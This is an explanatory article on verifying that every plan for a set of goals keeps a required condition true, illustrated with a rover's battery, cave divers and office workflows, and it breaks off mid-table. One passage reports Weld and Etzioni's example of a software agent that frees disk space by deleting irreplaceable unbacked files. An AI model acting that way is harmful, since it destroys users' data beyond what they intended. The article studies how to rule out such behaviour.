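# Verifying that every plan for a set of goals keeps a required condition true, and why predicting all futures becomes impractical

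## Agents, plans and conditions that must stay true

In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that chooses actions to reach goals. It can usually reach the same goals in many ways, some of which may break a condition that must hold throughout. For example, a robot may collect every sample it was assigned but run out of battery while doing so. Verifying the condition means establishing, before the agent acts, that no way of reaching the goals breaks it. This problem belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes courses of action, and to model checking, which exhaustively examines a model of a system for violations of a requirement. Designers of software agents also face it, because their programs choose between ready-made courses of action while running. The obvious method is to list every possible future and inspect each one, but this is practical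 only for small problems because the number of futures grows much faster than the description of the problem.

A plan for a Mars rover, for example, must keep the battery at or above a minimum charge. Engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers, sometimes give up science to meet that minimum. For day 1170 of the Curiosity mission, they dropped the disposal of a mineral sample and cut back some weather measurements. Since October 2023, JPL has also used a planning system that lets the Perseverance rover adjust its activities when the battery performs differently from the forecast.

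### States, actions and plans

A planner works on a model of the world. A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, and a transition is the change from one state to the next when the agent takes an action or an event occurs. A common way to describe an action is to list its preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and its effects, the changes it makes. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same. This format goes back to Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971), an early planning program.

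Consider a rover on a track of four cells, 0 to 3, with a depot in cell 0. Its state consists of its position, the charge in its battery and a record of whether it has visited cell 3. The battery holds at most B units. The rover has two kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move to an adjacent cell | Battery at least 1 | Position changes; battery falls by 1; if the new cell is 3, "cell 3 has been visited" becomes true |
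| Recharge | Rover at the depot | Battery rises to B |

At the start the rover is at the depot with a full battery and has not visited cell 3. The state has to record the visit because position and charge alone do not show whether the rover has already been to cell 3. With B = 7 there are 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 combinations of values, though the rover can never reach some of them, such as being in cell 3 without having visited it.

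A plan's goal set, G, contains the goals that the plan must achieve together. The rover's goal set has two members: "cell 3 has been visited" and "the rover is at the depot". The second goal is true at the start, but the rover's first move makes it false. Both goals must be true in the same state, so achieving each one at some point is not enough.

A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the starting state and that ends with the goals achieved. Usage varies on this point. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, calls any finite sequence of actions a plan and one that reaches the goals a solution; for verification it is simpler to keep the word "plan" for the sequences that succeed. The rover's plan ends at the first state in which both goals hold, so anything it does after coming home, such as driving out again on its last unit of charge, lies outside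 the plan. The most direct plan has six moves. With B = 7 it passes through these states:

| Moves made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Battery | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell 3 visited | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Planning researchers call this kind of model "classical". Nau lists its assumptions: the world is finite, one agent causes every change in it (there are no "exogenous events"), actions happen one at a time with certain outcomes, and the agent fully knows the current state. Most real environments violate these assumptions. Nau considers the resulting errors tolerable if they are rare and their consequences mild. That standard is reasonable when an error means that a delivery robot has to try a door twice, but less so when violating a condition leaves a rover stranded.

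### Achieving something and keeping something true

The goals in the rover's goal set are achievement goals. An agent with an achievement goal has to bring about a state, and it can drop the goal once it has done so. A maintenance goal is to keep something true, such as "the battery is never flat". *Goals in Agent Systems* (Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) distinguishes the two by time. An achievement goal requires a statement to hold eventually, while a maintenance goal requires it to hold always.

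Singh, in *Applying the Mu-Calculus in Planning and Reasoning about Action*, points out that achieving a condition takes a bounded number of steps, whereas maintaining one may require acting forever. Often, though, the agent needs the condition only until something else has happened. For instance, an agent with several goals has to protect the first result only while it works on the rest. Similarly, the rover's battery condition has to hold only until the plan ends.

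A running agent can pursue a maintenance goal reactively, by repairing the condition after it becomes false, or proactively, by acting when it predicts a violation. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) defines both in terms of achievement goals. When the agent finds the condition false, it adopts a recovery goal of making it true again. When the condition is still true but the agent predicts that it will fail, it adopts a preventive goal of changing that prediction.

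The rover cannot repair a violation of the condition "battery at least 1" after the fact, because with an empty battery in cell 2 it cannot move to the depot, the only place it can recharge. A reactive agent therefore needs a stricter condition than the one its designer cares about, as Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain with a different battery example in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*. On the four-cell track, the worst place to run low is cell 3, because returning from there uses three units. A rover that turns back as soon as its charge falls to 4, wherever it is, gets home with at least 1. This single threshold sometimes makes the rover turn back earlier than it needs to. From cell 1, for example, it gets home with three units left. A proactive rover can also use its position, and turn back only when its charge is one more than its distance from the depot.

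Wu and colleagues measured the difference on a larger version of this problem, taken from earlier work by Duff, Harland and Thangarajah. A simulated rover with a 40-unit battery had to visit random cells of a 20-by-20 grid with a depot in the middle. Each move used one unit of charge. The reactive rover had to keep more than 20 units, roughly the distance to the depot from the farthest corner. The proactive rover had to keep more units than the number of moves from its current cell to the depot. They ran both rules under two methods of choosing the next step, with up to 15 cells to visit, and the proactive rover used less charge under each method. All the rovers reached all their goals, so the experiment is evidence about how much charge the two kinds of maintenance use, but not about whether either could fail in situations that the runs did not include.

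According to *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), almost all agent-programming platforms of the time, including JACK, Jason and Jadex, handled only reactive maintenance goals, not proactive ones.

Neither kind guarantees that the condition holds continuously. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that their agents only try to restore the condition whenever it fails and to prevent failures they can foresee. A maintenance goal is something an agent works towards, while a maintenance condition is a statement about the state that must stay true while the agent acts. The condition can be required of an agent that has no such goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues similarly distinguish the goals an agent pursues from the specifications of desired behaviour that engineers use to verify software.

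### Agents with ready-made plans

Much of the research on maintenance goals concerns belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Such an agent stores beliefs about the world, desires (goals it would like to reach) and intentions (goals it has committed itself to, with the means it has chosen for them). Its programmer supplies a plan library, a collection of ready-made plans, and the agent usually chooses from these while it runs instead of working out its actions from scratch. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes each plan as having a trigger that makes it relevant, a context that must be true before the agent can start it, and a body of actions and subgoals. Each subgoal leaves a further choice open, so a plan does not fix the full sequence of actions in advance.

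A goal-plan tree displays these choices. Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2017), in *Progressing Intention Progression*, describe its two kinds of branching. Below a goal stand the alternative plans for it, of which the agent needs only one; below a plan stand its steps and subgoals, all of which the agent must complete. Suppose the rover's programmer has written one plan for driving straight to cell 3 and back, and another that begins with a short test of the wheels:

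```
GOAL: cell 3 has been visited, rover is at the depot
|
+-- PLAN "direct trip"
|     +-- move to 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0
|
+-- PLAN "wheel test first"
      +-- move to 1, 0
      +-- SUBGOAL: ready to leave
      |     +-- PLAN "top up": recharge
      |     +-- PLAN "leave at once": no action
      +-- move to 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0
```

The tree allows three sequences of actions. The direct trip takes six moves, the sequence with the wheel test takes eight actions, and adding a recharge after the test makes it nine. A real library might contain hundreds of such choices, and an agent with several goals can also alternate between steps from different goals' trees.

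The agent makes these choices as it acts. Logan and colleagues contrast this with planners that also break large tasks into smaller ones but complete a conflict-free solution before the first action. Such a planner can be slow to respond when the world changes. A BDI agent concentrates on the next step and responds quickly, but nobody knows in advance which route through the tree it will take. According to *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which concerns automatically revising an agent's strategy when its goals change, mainstream BDI methods do not guarantee safety or ensure that an agent can still achieve all its goals together.

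Sometimes the program does not contain the condition. Bordini and colleagues give the example of a robot that returns to its charging station when a low-battery event occurs. This reaction serves a maintenance task, to "keep the battery level not lower than some threshold", but in the usual style of programming the plan contains only the reaction, and only the designer knows the task. Anyone who wants to verify the agent first has to work out the condition and state it.

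### The question to verify

For the rover the maintenance condition, C, is "battery at least 1". The question is whether every plan for the goal set keeps it true:

**For every plan p, if p achieves G, then C holds in every state along p.**

In symbols, where "states(p)" stands for all the states that the agent passes through, including the starting state and the last one:

**∀p [ achieves(p, G) → ∀s ∈ states(p): C(s) ]**

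The statement is true only if every plan that achieves the goals keeps the condition true throughout, so a single plan that breaks it makes the statement false, however many others are harmless. When B = 8, the direct trip brings the rover home with two units left, and so does the wheel test followed by a recharge. But if the rover tests its wheels and leaves without recharging, it makes eight moves on eight units and arrives with an empty battery, achieving both goals but breaking the condition in the last state. The formula as it stands includes this plan, although one could argue that plans with removable actions, such as the wheel test, should not count.

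With a smaller battery of B = 6, the statement is false, and every plan breaks the condition. Between its last departure from the depot and its return from cell 3, the rover makes at least six moves with no chance to recharge, so it returns with an empty battery. With B = 5, the rover can reach cell 3 but cannot get back. No plan exists, so the statement is true because there is no plan to break the condition. A positive answer therefore doesn't show that the agent can reach its goals, which requires a separate check.

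Safety requirements often take the form "C holds in every state". Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of property that a correct program should have: safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, informally described a safety property as one stating that a "bad thing" does not happen during execution. In one of Lamport's examples, which closely resembles the battery, one program puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out, and the number of messages must never fall below zero or exceed the limit. Lamport required this of every execution, whereas the rover's question concerns only executions that achieve its goals. With B = 7, a rover that shuttles between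 cells 0 and 1 without recharging stops in cell 1 with a flat battery. This breaks the condition, but the journey is not a counterexample because the rover never achieves its goals.

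## What it means to maintain a condition

In the rover's verification question, the battery condition must hold in every state along a plan. In ordinary speech, "maintain" often means less. A landlord maintains a house even if things sometimes break, as long as somebody repairs them. Researchers have precisely defined several such weaker meanings. These definitions differ on whether an agent is responsible for violations present at the start, whether it may break the condition temporarily, and whether it must repair what others break.

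### True in every state

In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, □C ("always C") means that C is true in every state of the sequence. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to planning but states it negatively. The designer names an "avoid condition", such as "the battery is flat", which must be false in the starting state and after every action of the plan. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* uses the same idea for BDI agents, with the example of travelling to a location without exceeding a gradient of 5%.

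A designer can build the requirement into a planning model by adding C to the preconditions of every action and to the goals. The rover's moves already have this precondition, so a plan can break C only at the depot, either on the final arrival or on an earlier visit just before recharging.

### No new violations

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) addresses agents that carry out an order in a harmful way. In one scenario, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. To rule this out, Weld and Etzioni proposed a kind of constraint called dont-disturb, which they defined for the classical model.

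Let W₀ describe the starting state, and let Wⱼ describe the state after the j-th of a plan's n actions. C may contain variables, such as f for any file. A substitution θ replaces the variables with particular objects, and Cθ is the resulting instance of C. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

**if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ**

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. In words, every instance of C that held at the start must still hold after each action. For the disk example, Weld and Etzioni write:

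**dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )**

The constraint requires that, for each file f, either a copy of f is on tape or f still exists. Deleting a file that has no copy would violate both conditions, so the constraint forbids it. The agent may copy the file to tape and then delete it. If it can free the space only by destroying valuable files, it should refuse, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's orders.

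This reading differs from "always C" when part of C is false at the start. Suppose C requires all of a user's files to be protected from reading, but one is already readable. Then □C is false whatever the agent does, while dont-disturb(C) is satisfied as long as the agent exposes no other files. If every instance of C is true at the start, as when a rover sets out with a full battery, the two readings are equivalent.

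The formula does not protect a condition that is initially false. Suppose a rover starts at the depot with a flat battery. "Battery at least 1" has no variables, so its only instance is false, and dont-disturb(C) imposes no restriction. The rover could recharge, drive off and run flat again without violating the constraint. Weld and Etzioni also describe the constraint informally as a ban on any action that makes C false, which is stricter than their formula because it forbids the rover from running flat again.

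Weld and Etzioni tie the constraint to the starting state because designers and users may give an agent many constraints, which could contradict each other. When constraints require conditions to hold over a stretch of time, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of them is consistent. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Even dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)) are compatible, and together they require the agent to leave every instance of P as it found it. (Weld and Etzioni combine the two into one constraint on P(x) ∧ ¬P(x). Under their own formula, that constraint rules out nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start.) But an agent may be unable to reach its goals even when its constraints are consistent, and an agent with many constraints may have to refuse most of its orders.

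### Back in order at the end

Dont-disturb also rules out some sensible behaviour. An agent that has to search a compressed mail file must uncompress it first, which makes "the file is compressed" false. For conditions like this, Weld and Etzioni define restore, which concerns only the final state, Wₙ. A plan satisfies restore(C) with respect to the goal G if, for every θ:

**if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ**

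The second alternative covers goals that require the condition to be false. A user who asks for an uncompressed file should not find it compressed afterwards. A less clear case is a goal that does not mention the file but can only be achieved by leaving it uncompressed. A plan for such a goal does not satisfy the formula, but Weld and Etzioni want the agent to carry it out anyway, because they rank tidiness below the user's orders.

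An agent can satisfy restore constraints by adding clean-up goals to its goal set. For example, with a six-unit battery, the rover returns home with no charge left. If the agent adds "battery at least 1" to the goal set, the plan includes one more action after arrival, in which the rover recharges. This longer plan satisfies restore(C) but violates both □C and dont-disturb(C).

Weld and Etzioni expect cleaning up to be easy in many settings, since most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. Some actions are not, and some plans have to consume things, as making an omelette consumes eggs. They suggest limiting consumption with a further constraint, but to find the plan that consumes least, the agent may have to examine every plan for the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, also compare plans, looking for those that minimise side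 effects, which they define by the consequences for other agents' ability to act. The smallest possible side effect depends on which plans are available, so this approach does not give a fixed condition that can be checked on each plan separately.

### Repaired after each disturbance

The definitions of dont-disturb and restore assume that only the agent changes the world. Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) proposed a definition of maintenance for agents whose surroundings also change on their own in *Maintainability*. Baral, Eiter and colleagues later developed it in full in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*.

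One example from Baral and colleagues is a customer-service department that wants to keep its inbox empty. Requests arrive whatever the agent does, so □C, "always empty", fails with the first message. They consider this formula too strong because they understand maintenance to involve things going wrong and somebody putting them right. They also find □◇C, "always eventually C", too strong, though it requires only that whenever C is false, it becomes true again later. If requests arrive fast enough, even a diligent agent never empties the inbox, and so fails to satisfy the formula, as does an agent that never opens a message. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases because it describes sequences of states, which do not record who caused each transition.

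Their alternative is k-maintainability. A control is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. A state is reachable if it can arise from the start when the agent follows its control and outside events can interrupt at any point. The control k-maintains C if, from every reachable state, the agent reaches within k transitions a state where C holds, provided that nothing interferes during that time. If something does interfere, the agent ends up in another reachable state and the count starts again. With k = 0, C must be true in every reachable state, which is the "always" reading.

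Baral and colleagues illustrate the definition with two buffers that hold up to three objects each. Objects arrive in the first buffer. To keep it empty, the agent moves them one at a time to the second buffer, where it processes and removes them. In the worst case both buffers are full, and the agent needs three steps to clear the second and three more to move the first buffer's objects into it. The condition is therefore 6-maintainable, although a steady stream of arrivals could keep the first buffer occupied forever. Emptying both buffers takes up to nine steps.

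Under this definition, the agent is not at fault if the condition fails while disturbances keep coming. That is fair to the agent, but it does not protect anyone who depends on the condition. A designer therefore also needs to know how much time passes between disturbances, because a guarantee for k = 6 is worth little if one occurs every five steps.

The table applies the four readings to four cases, with k = 1 in the last column. Any two readings give different results for at least one case.

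| Condition and case | Always C | Dont-disturb | Restore | 1-maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at least 1: the rover starts flat at the depot, recharges to 7 and makes the direct trip | broken | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Battery at least 1: the rover starts with a full battery of 6, makes the direct trip and recharges on return | broken | broken | satisfied | satisfied |
| File compressed: the agent uncompresses the file, searches it and compresses it again | broken | broken | satisfied | broken |
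| Inbox empty: there are messages at the start and the agent does nothing | broken | satisfied | satisfied | broken |

The third case would pass with k = 2, because the agent needs two more steps after uncompressing the file. In the fourth case, dont-disturb and restore impose no requirement, because the messages were there before the agent began.

### Violations that cannot be undone

In *Maintenance commitments*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023) make a similar case against "always C" for promises between agents. A gardener who has promised a green lawn treats it when it turns brown. A homeowner who misses a mortgage payment can pay later with a penalty, and an aircraft manufacturer services an engine that has worn out. Under the "always" reading, each of them would have broken the promise at the first lapse.

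But a dead lawn never turns green again, so Telang and colleagues give each commitment a failure condition as well as a maintenance condition. The gardener has to restore a brown lawn, and violates the commitment if the lawn dies. The gardener must avoid the failure condition in every state until the contract expires, so the strict reading still applies to damage that can't be repaired. K-maintainability has a similar limit. If outside events can put the agent in a state from which it can never restore C, no value of k is large enough, and the condition is not maintainable under Baral and colleagues' definition.

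If the rover's battery goes flat at the depot, one recharge fixes it, so this case is like the brown lawn. In any other cell the rover can't recover, as with the dead lawn. Suppose a fault could drain the battery at any moment. A rover that never leaves the depot would 1-maintain C by recharging after each fault, but a rover that drives to cell 3 would not k-maintain C for any k.

The argument against "always C" is therefore convincing only where the agent can repair a violation without unacceptable loss. One could replace the rover's condition with "never flat away from the depot", which forbids only the violations the rover cannot repair. The original condition is stricter, since it also rules out using the last unit of charge to reach the depot. An engineer may still prefer it, because the model counts only the energy used for driving, and other parts of the rover also need power.

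### Invariants and inductive invariants

Even under the strict reading, three claims are easy to confuse: C is true in every state the agent could reach, no single transition can make C false, and an agent that chooses well can keep C true.

An invariant is a statement that is true in every reachable state, meaning every state that some sequence of actions or events can produce from the start. "Battery at least 1" is not an invariant for the rover, because shuttling between cells 0 and 1 eventually drains the battery. With B = 7, however, a weaker statement is an invariant, namely that the battery is at least 1 whenever the rover is at the depot. This holds because the sum of the rover's cell number and its charge is always odd. The sum starts at 7, and a recharge at the depot returns it to 7. A move outwards raises the cell number by 1 and lowers the charge by 1, so the sum stays the same.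 A move towards the depot lowers both by 1, so the sum falls by 2. At the depot the cell number is 0, so the charge is odd and cannot be 0.

An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that no single transition can make false. "Cell number plus charge is odd" is an inductive invariant. One can confirm this by checking each action separately, without considering how the rover got where it is.

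The statement about the depot is an invariant, but it is not inductive. If the rover is in cell 1 with one unit left, the statement is true because the rover is not at the depot, but a move to the depot makes it false. With B = 7 the rover can never be in this state, because the sum would be even. However, someone who checks each transition separately, knowing only that the depot statement holds beforehand, cannot rule the state out.

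In *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016) use the related notion of a trap, a statement that stays true once it becomes true. They state that an invariant is the same as a trap that is true at the start. This is correct for reachable states alone. Over all 64 combinations of position, charge and visit record, the depot statement is a counterexample, because it is an invariant but not a trap.

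When B = 7, the sum also shows that every plan keeps C true, even though C is not an invariant. If the battery is flat, the cell number is odd, so the rover is stranded in cell 1 or cell 3 and never completes a plan.

### Dead ends

Suppose the rover with B = 7 drives to cell 1, returns to the depot and then drives to cell 3 without recharging. It arrives with two units. C has been true in every state so far, and it will still be true after the next move, which leaves one unit. But the depot is three moves away, and the second move back strands the rover in cell 1 with a flat battery. The rover could keep C true by staying in cell 3, but then it would never achieve its second goal.

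A state like this is a dead end, meaning that the agent can no longer achieve its goals without breaking the maintenance condition. Planning researchers often use the term more narrowly. Lipovetzky and colleagues and Steinmetz and colleagues apply it only to states from which the goals can't be reached at all. The state with the rover in cell 3 and two units left is a dead end in this sense too. If the rover had made the same journey with B = 8, it would have three units left and could get home, but it would arrive with a flat battery, so that state is a dead end only in the broader sense. Steinmetz and colleagues cover both cases with the term "φ-unsolvable", which describes a state from which no plan avoids φ, the avoid condition.

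In some dead ends, the agent can still take many actions. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. Lipovetzky and colleagues describe a box in the middle of a 3-by-3 grid that has to go to the cell directly above it. If the player pushes it in any other direction, it reaches an edge and can never get to the goal. The player can keep pushing the box along the edge, but it stays within the seven cells other than the middle and the goal. "The box is in one of those seven cells" is therefore a trap, and every state that satisfies it is a dead end.

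Steinmetz and colleagues extend traps to take account of an avoid condition. Their version is a set of states with two properties: every goal state in the set violates the maintenance condition, and every transition out of the set starts or ends in a state that violates it. All the states in such a set are dead ends. For the rover, take the states in which the charge is no greater than the distance to the depot:

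- The only goal states in the set have the rover at the depot with no charge, which violates C.
- A move towards the depot lowers the charge and the distance by 1 each. A move away lowers the charge and raises the distance. In both cases the charge is still no greater than the distance, so no move leaves the set.
- A recharge does leave the set, but within the set the rover can recharge only when it is at the depot with a flat battery, after C has already failed.

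The rover therefore has to keep its charge greater than its distance from the depot, as the proactive rover does. This stronger condition isn't an invariant, because it holds in cell 2 with three units of charge but fails after one more move outwards. But whenever it holds, the rover can preserve it by moving towards the depot, or by recharging if it is already there. An agent can keep such a condition true by choosing the right actions, although the model also allows actions that break it. If B is at least 7, the condition also keeps the goals achievable, because the rover can always return to the depot with charge left, recharge and make the direct trip.

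Whether the rover can keep C true while achieving its goals and whether every plan does so are separate questions, and the rover's four battery sizes give all four combinations of answers:

| Battery size B | Can the rover achieve its goals while keeping C true? | Does every plan keep C true? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | yes, because there are no plans |
| 6 | no | no |
| 7 | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | no |

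With B = 8, the direct trip is harmless but the wheel test without a recharge is not, and an agent that is free to choose needs to tell them apart before it commits to one. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2007) argue that an agent can ensure that it satisfies its maintenance goals only by looking ahead, because an action may do no harm at first and still lead to a violation later. They also consider agents whose maintenance goals are so restrictive that every way of reaching the other goals violates them. The rover with B = 6 is in that position, since its starting state is already a dead end. Looking ahead can reveal the conflict, but the rover still has to give up either the visit to cell 3 or the condition on its battery.

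## Which plans "every plan" covers

With a battery of 8 units, the rover can reach its goals safely or unsafely. Whether it "keeps its battery charged" therefore depends on which courses of action the question is about. Someone who asks it could mean at least four different things:

| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Every action sequence keeps C true | ∀σ: keeps(σ, C) |
| Every plan keeps C true | ∀σ [ achieves(σ, G) → keeps(σ, C) ] |
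| Some plan keeps C true | ∃σ [ achieves(σ, G) ∧ keeps(σ, C) ] |
| The agent has a strategy that achieves G and keeps C true, whatever the environment does | ∃f ∀e [ achieves(run(f, e), G) ∧ keeps(run(f, e), C) ] |

Here σ is any sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the start, and keeps(σ, C) means that C holds in every state along σ. A strategy f is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far, e is one way the environment could behave, and run(f, e) is the resulting course of events.

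### Every action sequence

C is an invariant if every action sequence keeps it true. The rover's battery condition is not an invariant. Requiring one makes sense when somebody, such as an attacker with no interest in the owner's goals, might take any action the system permits. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws in such systems by giving a planner the forbidden state as its goal. Any plan it finds is a way to reach that state, and if no plan exists, nobody can reach it.

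Their example is an office workflow. An applicant has submitted all the documents, but there are concerns about the client. Staff can complete the application, escalate it because of the concerns, or directly approve it once it is complete. No application should be both escalated and approved, but the rules let staff complete an application, escalate it and then approve it. One repair is to allow direct approval only for clients known to be safe. Another is to remove "escalated" from the effects of escalating, but this meets the requirement only because the workflow no longer records the escalation. Pozanco and colleagues developed algorithms that look for the fewest changes that make the forbidden state unreachable. They caution that the best repair depends on what the actions mean, and that a local repair can create a new flaw elsewhere.

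### Every plan, or at least one

Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, say that one property of plans entails another if all plans with the first property also have the second. The claim that every plan keeps C true means that "achieves G" entails "keeps C true". This is vacuously true if no plan achieves G, as when a battery of 5 units leaves the rover with no plan.

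Finding one plan that avoids every forbidden state proves that some plan keeps C true. That is enough if the agent is going to follow that plan, but not if a different planner, or a later version of the same one, might return another. With B = 8, one planner could send the rover on the direct trip and another could add a wheel test that drains the battery.

### A strategy that works whatever happens

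In the classical model, the outcome of each action is certain, so a strategy produces only one sequence of actions, and having a safe strategy is the same as having a safe plan. This is no longer true when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the rover's wheels sometimes slip, so that a move uses two units of charge instead of one, and the rover finds out only afterwards. The trip to cell 3 and back then uses between 6 and 12 units.

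- With B = 13 or more, the rover can drive straight there and back and is certain to arrive with charge left.
- With B = 11 or 12, it can guarantee that the battery never runs flat, but not that it ever finishes. It should go on from cell 2 only if it has at least 9 units left, and otherwise return, recharge and try again. If the wheels slip on every move, it keeps trying forever.
- With B = 7 to 10, the rover gets home safely if it is lucky, but every attempt to reach cell 3 risks a flat battery.

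*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) describes such cases as a game in which a hostile player and a friendly player choose the outcomes of the agent's actions. A "strong" plan succeeds even if the hostile player chooses every outcome, and a "weak" plan succeeds if the friendly player does. A "strong cyclic" plan is in between, because it always leaves the friendly player a way to reach the goal, however long the hostile player has chosen the outcomes. The three groups of battery sizes allow a strong, a strong cyclic and a weak plan respectively.

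In this game, "all" and "some" refer to the possible outcomes of a single plan, so we can't infer anything about other plans from a strong one. For example, with B = 13, a rover that drives back and forth once between cells 2 and 3 makes eight moves, and if its wheels slip on five of them, it returns home with an empty battery.

In *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues use strong strategies for agents whose goals change while they run. They call goals "realizable" if the agent can achieve them jointly no matter how the environment behaves. Each goal has a priority. When the agent receives a new goal, the system checks whether it is realizable together with all higher-priority goals, given what has already happened. If it isn't, the agent refuses it. Otherwise, the agent adopts it, then goes through the lower-priority goals in order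 and drops any that are not realizable together with the goals it has kept. For example, an agent with four goals that receives a new one ranked second might drop its old third goal but keep its old fourth. Some earlier accounts of changing goals required only that the goals be consistent with each other and with what the agent knows, which does not ensure that the agent can achieve them.

The system was tested on a vehicle that travels between locations and may get a flat tyre on any journey. The vehicle received a new goal at every step, each requiring a longer tour than the last. With five locations, the faster of the two implementations accepted 27 of 30 goals before it ran out of time or memory. With ten locations, it accepted 12.

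A developer can write the maintenance condition into such a goal as "reach G, with C true in every state until then". If the system finds a strategy and the agent follows it, C holds, even if thousands of other plans would violate C. But whether a safe strategy exists and whether every plan is safe are separate questions, and for the ordinary rover the answers differ at both B = 5 and B = 8.

### Counting only plans that reach the goals

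People who verify planning models often search for any action sequence that breaks the required condition, without specifying a goal. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) argues that this produces false alarms, because a planner would never return most of these sequences.

Shrinah and Eder give the example of a microwave oven whose goal is to heat and whose safety condition is that it never enters an error state. Starting the oven with the door open leads to an error, so a search with no goal reports "start the oven" as a counterexample. But this action does not heat anything, and they say it is not part of any valid plan for heating. The valid plan is to close the door and then start the oven, which causes no error. The counterexample is therefore a false alarm if only a planner operates the oven, but a person may well start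 it with the door open and cause the error.

Shrinah and Eder make the same objection to an earlier study by Smith and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a planning model could lead a spacecraft to waste resources and miss its science goals. The planner had to schedule five activities that produce data. The buffer held four blocks of data, and two other activities could free space in it. The model checker found a schedule that used both of the space-freeing activities at the beginning, when the buffer was empty. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer, leaving no room for data from the fifth. Shrinah and Eder reject this counterexample because the schedule does not achieve the goal, so no sound planner would return it.

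That is true, but here the condition being tested, that every plan schedules five data-producing activities, is the same as the goal. If only plans that achieve the goal count, every plan satisfies the condition by definition. The rejected schedule is still useful because it shows that a system that commits to one activity at a time could reach this dead end.

Shrinah and Eder define a valid counterexample as a sequence of actions that breaks the safety condition, achieves the goal from the given starting state, and cannot be shortened by leaving out actions and still achieve the goal. The last requirement excludes redundant plans. Without it, someone could insert a dangerous detour into a harmless plan and present the result as a flaw in the model. They also check beforehand that the goal is achievable, to avoid vacuous answers.

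To illustrate the definition, they used a standard planning problem about cave diving. A diver carries up to four oxygen tanks and uses up one for every swim between neighbouring locations and one for every photo. The diver can surface only at the entrance. The safety condition is that the diver never drowns, which in the model means being at an underwater location other than the entrance with no full tank, either carried or left there. The goal is to photograph the first location beyond the entrance and return to the surface. They ran four checks with Spin, a model checker, and used the planner MIPS-XXL for all but the third:

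| What the search looked for | What it returned |
|---|---|
| A drowning, with no goal | Prepare one tank, enter the water and swim to the first location, where the diver has no oxygen left |
| A drowning and a photo | Prepare two tanks, enter the water, swim to the first location and take the photo, which uses the last tank |
| A drowning, a photo and a return to the surface, in any order | Prepare four tanks, take the photo, return to the surface, then enter the water again and swim out on the last tank |
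| A drowning before the diver has both taken the photo and surfaced | Nothing, after an exhaustive search |

Shrinah and Eder conclude that the model is safe for this goal and that the other three results are false alarms. However, the last search returned nothing mainly because the goal requires the diver to return to the surface. In this model, a diver without oxygen cannot swim and there is no second diver to bring a tank, so a diver who drowns cannot return to the surface. The search would have returned nothing however many ways of drowning the model contained. A check restricted to goal-achieving plans cannot find failures of C that make the goals unreachable, and these are often the worst failures.

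If a user asks for a photo but forgets to ask for the diver back, the planner can produce a plan in which the diver drowns, as the search for a drowning and a photo shows. Shrinah and Eder regard such a goal as illegal, but then someone has to make sure that no user sets one. Adding the diver's return to the goal removes this counterexample, but adding a goal can also create one. If a rover with B = 6 only has to visit cell 3, its shortest plan ends with three units left, but if it also has to come home, it arrives with none. Shrinah and Eder accept that each result applies to a single goal, so an engineer would have to repeat the check for every goal the planner might receive.

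### The rover with seven and eight units

With B = 7, restricting the search to goal-achieving plans changes the answer. A search with no goal finds a violation in which the rover shuttles between cells 0 and 1 until its battery is flat. The restricted search finds no violations, because a rover with a flat battery never completes a plan. As with the drowned diver, the restriction excludes the worst violations.

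With B = 8, the answer also depends on whether redundant plans count. Consider a rover that goes back and forth once between cells 2 and 3 before returning:

| Move | start | right | right | right | left | right | left | left | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Battery | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

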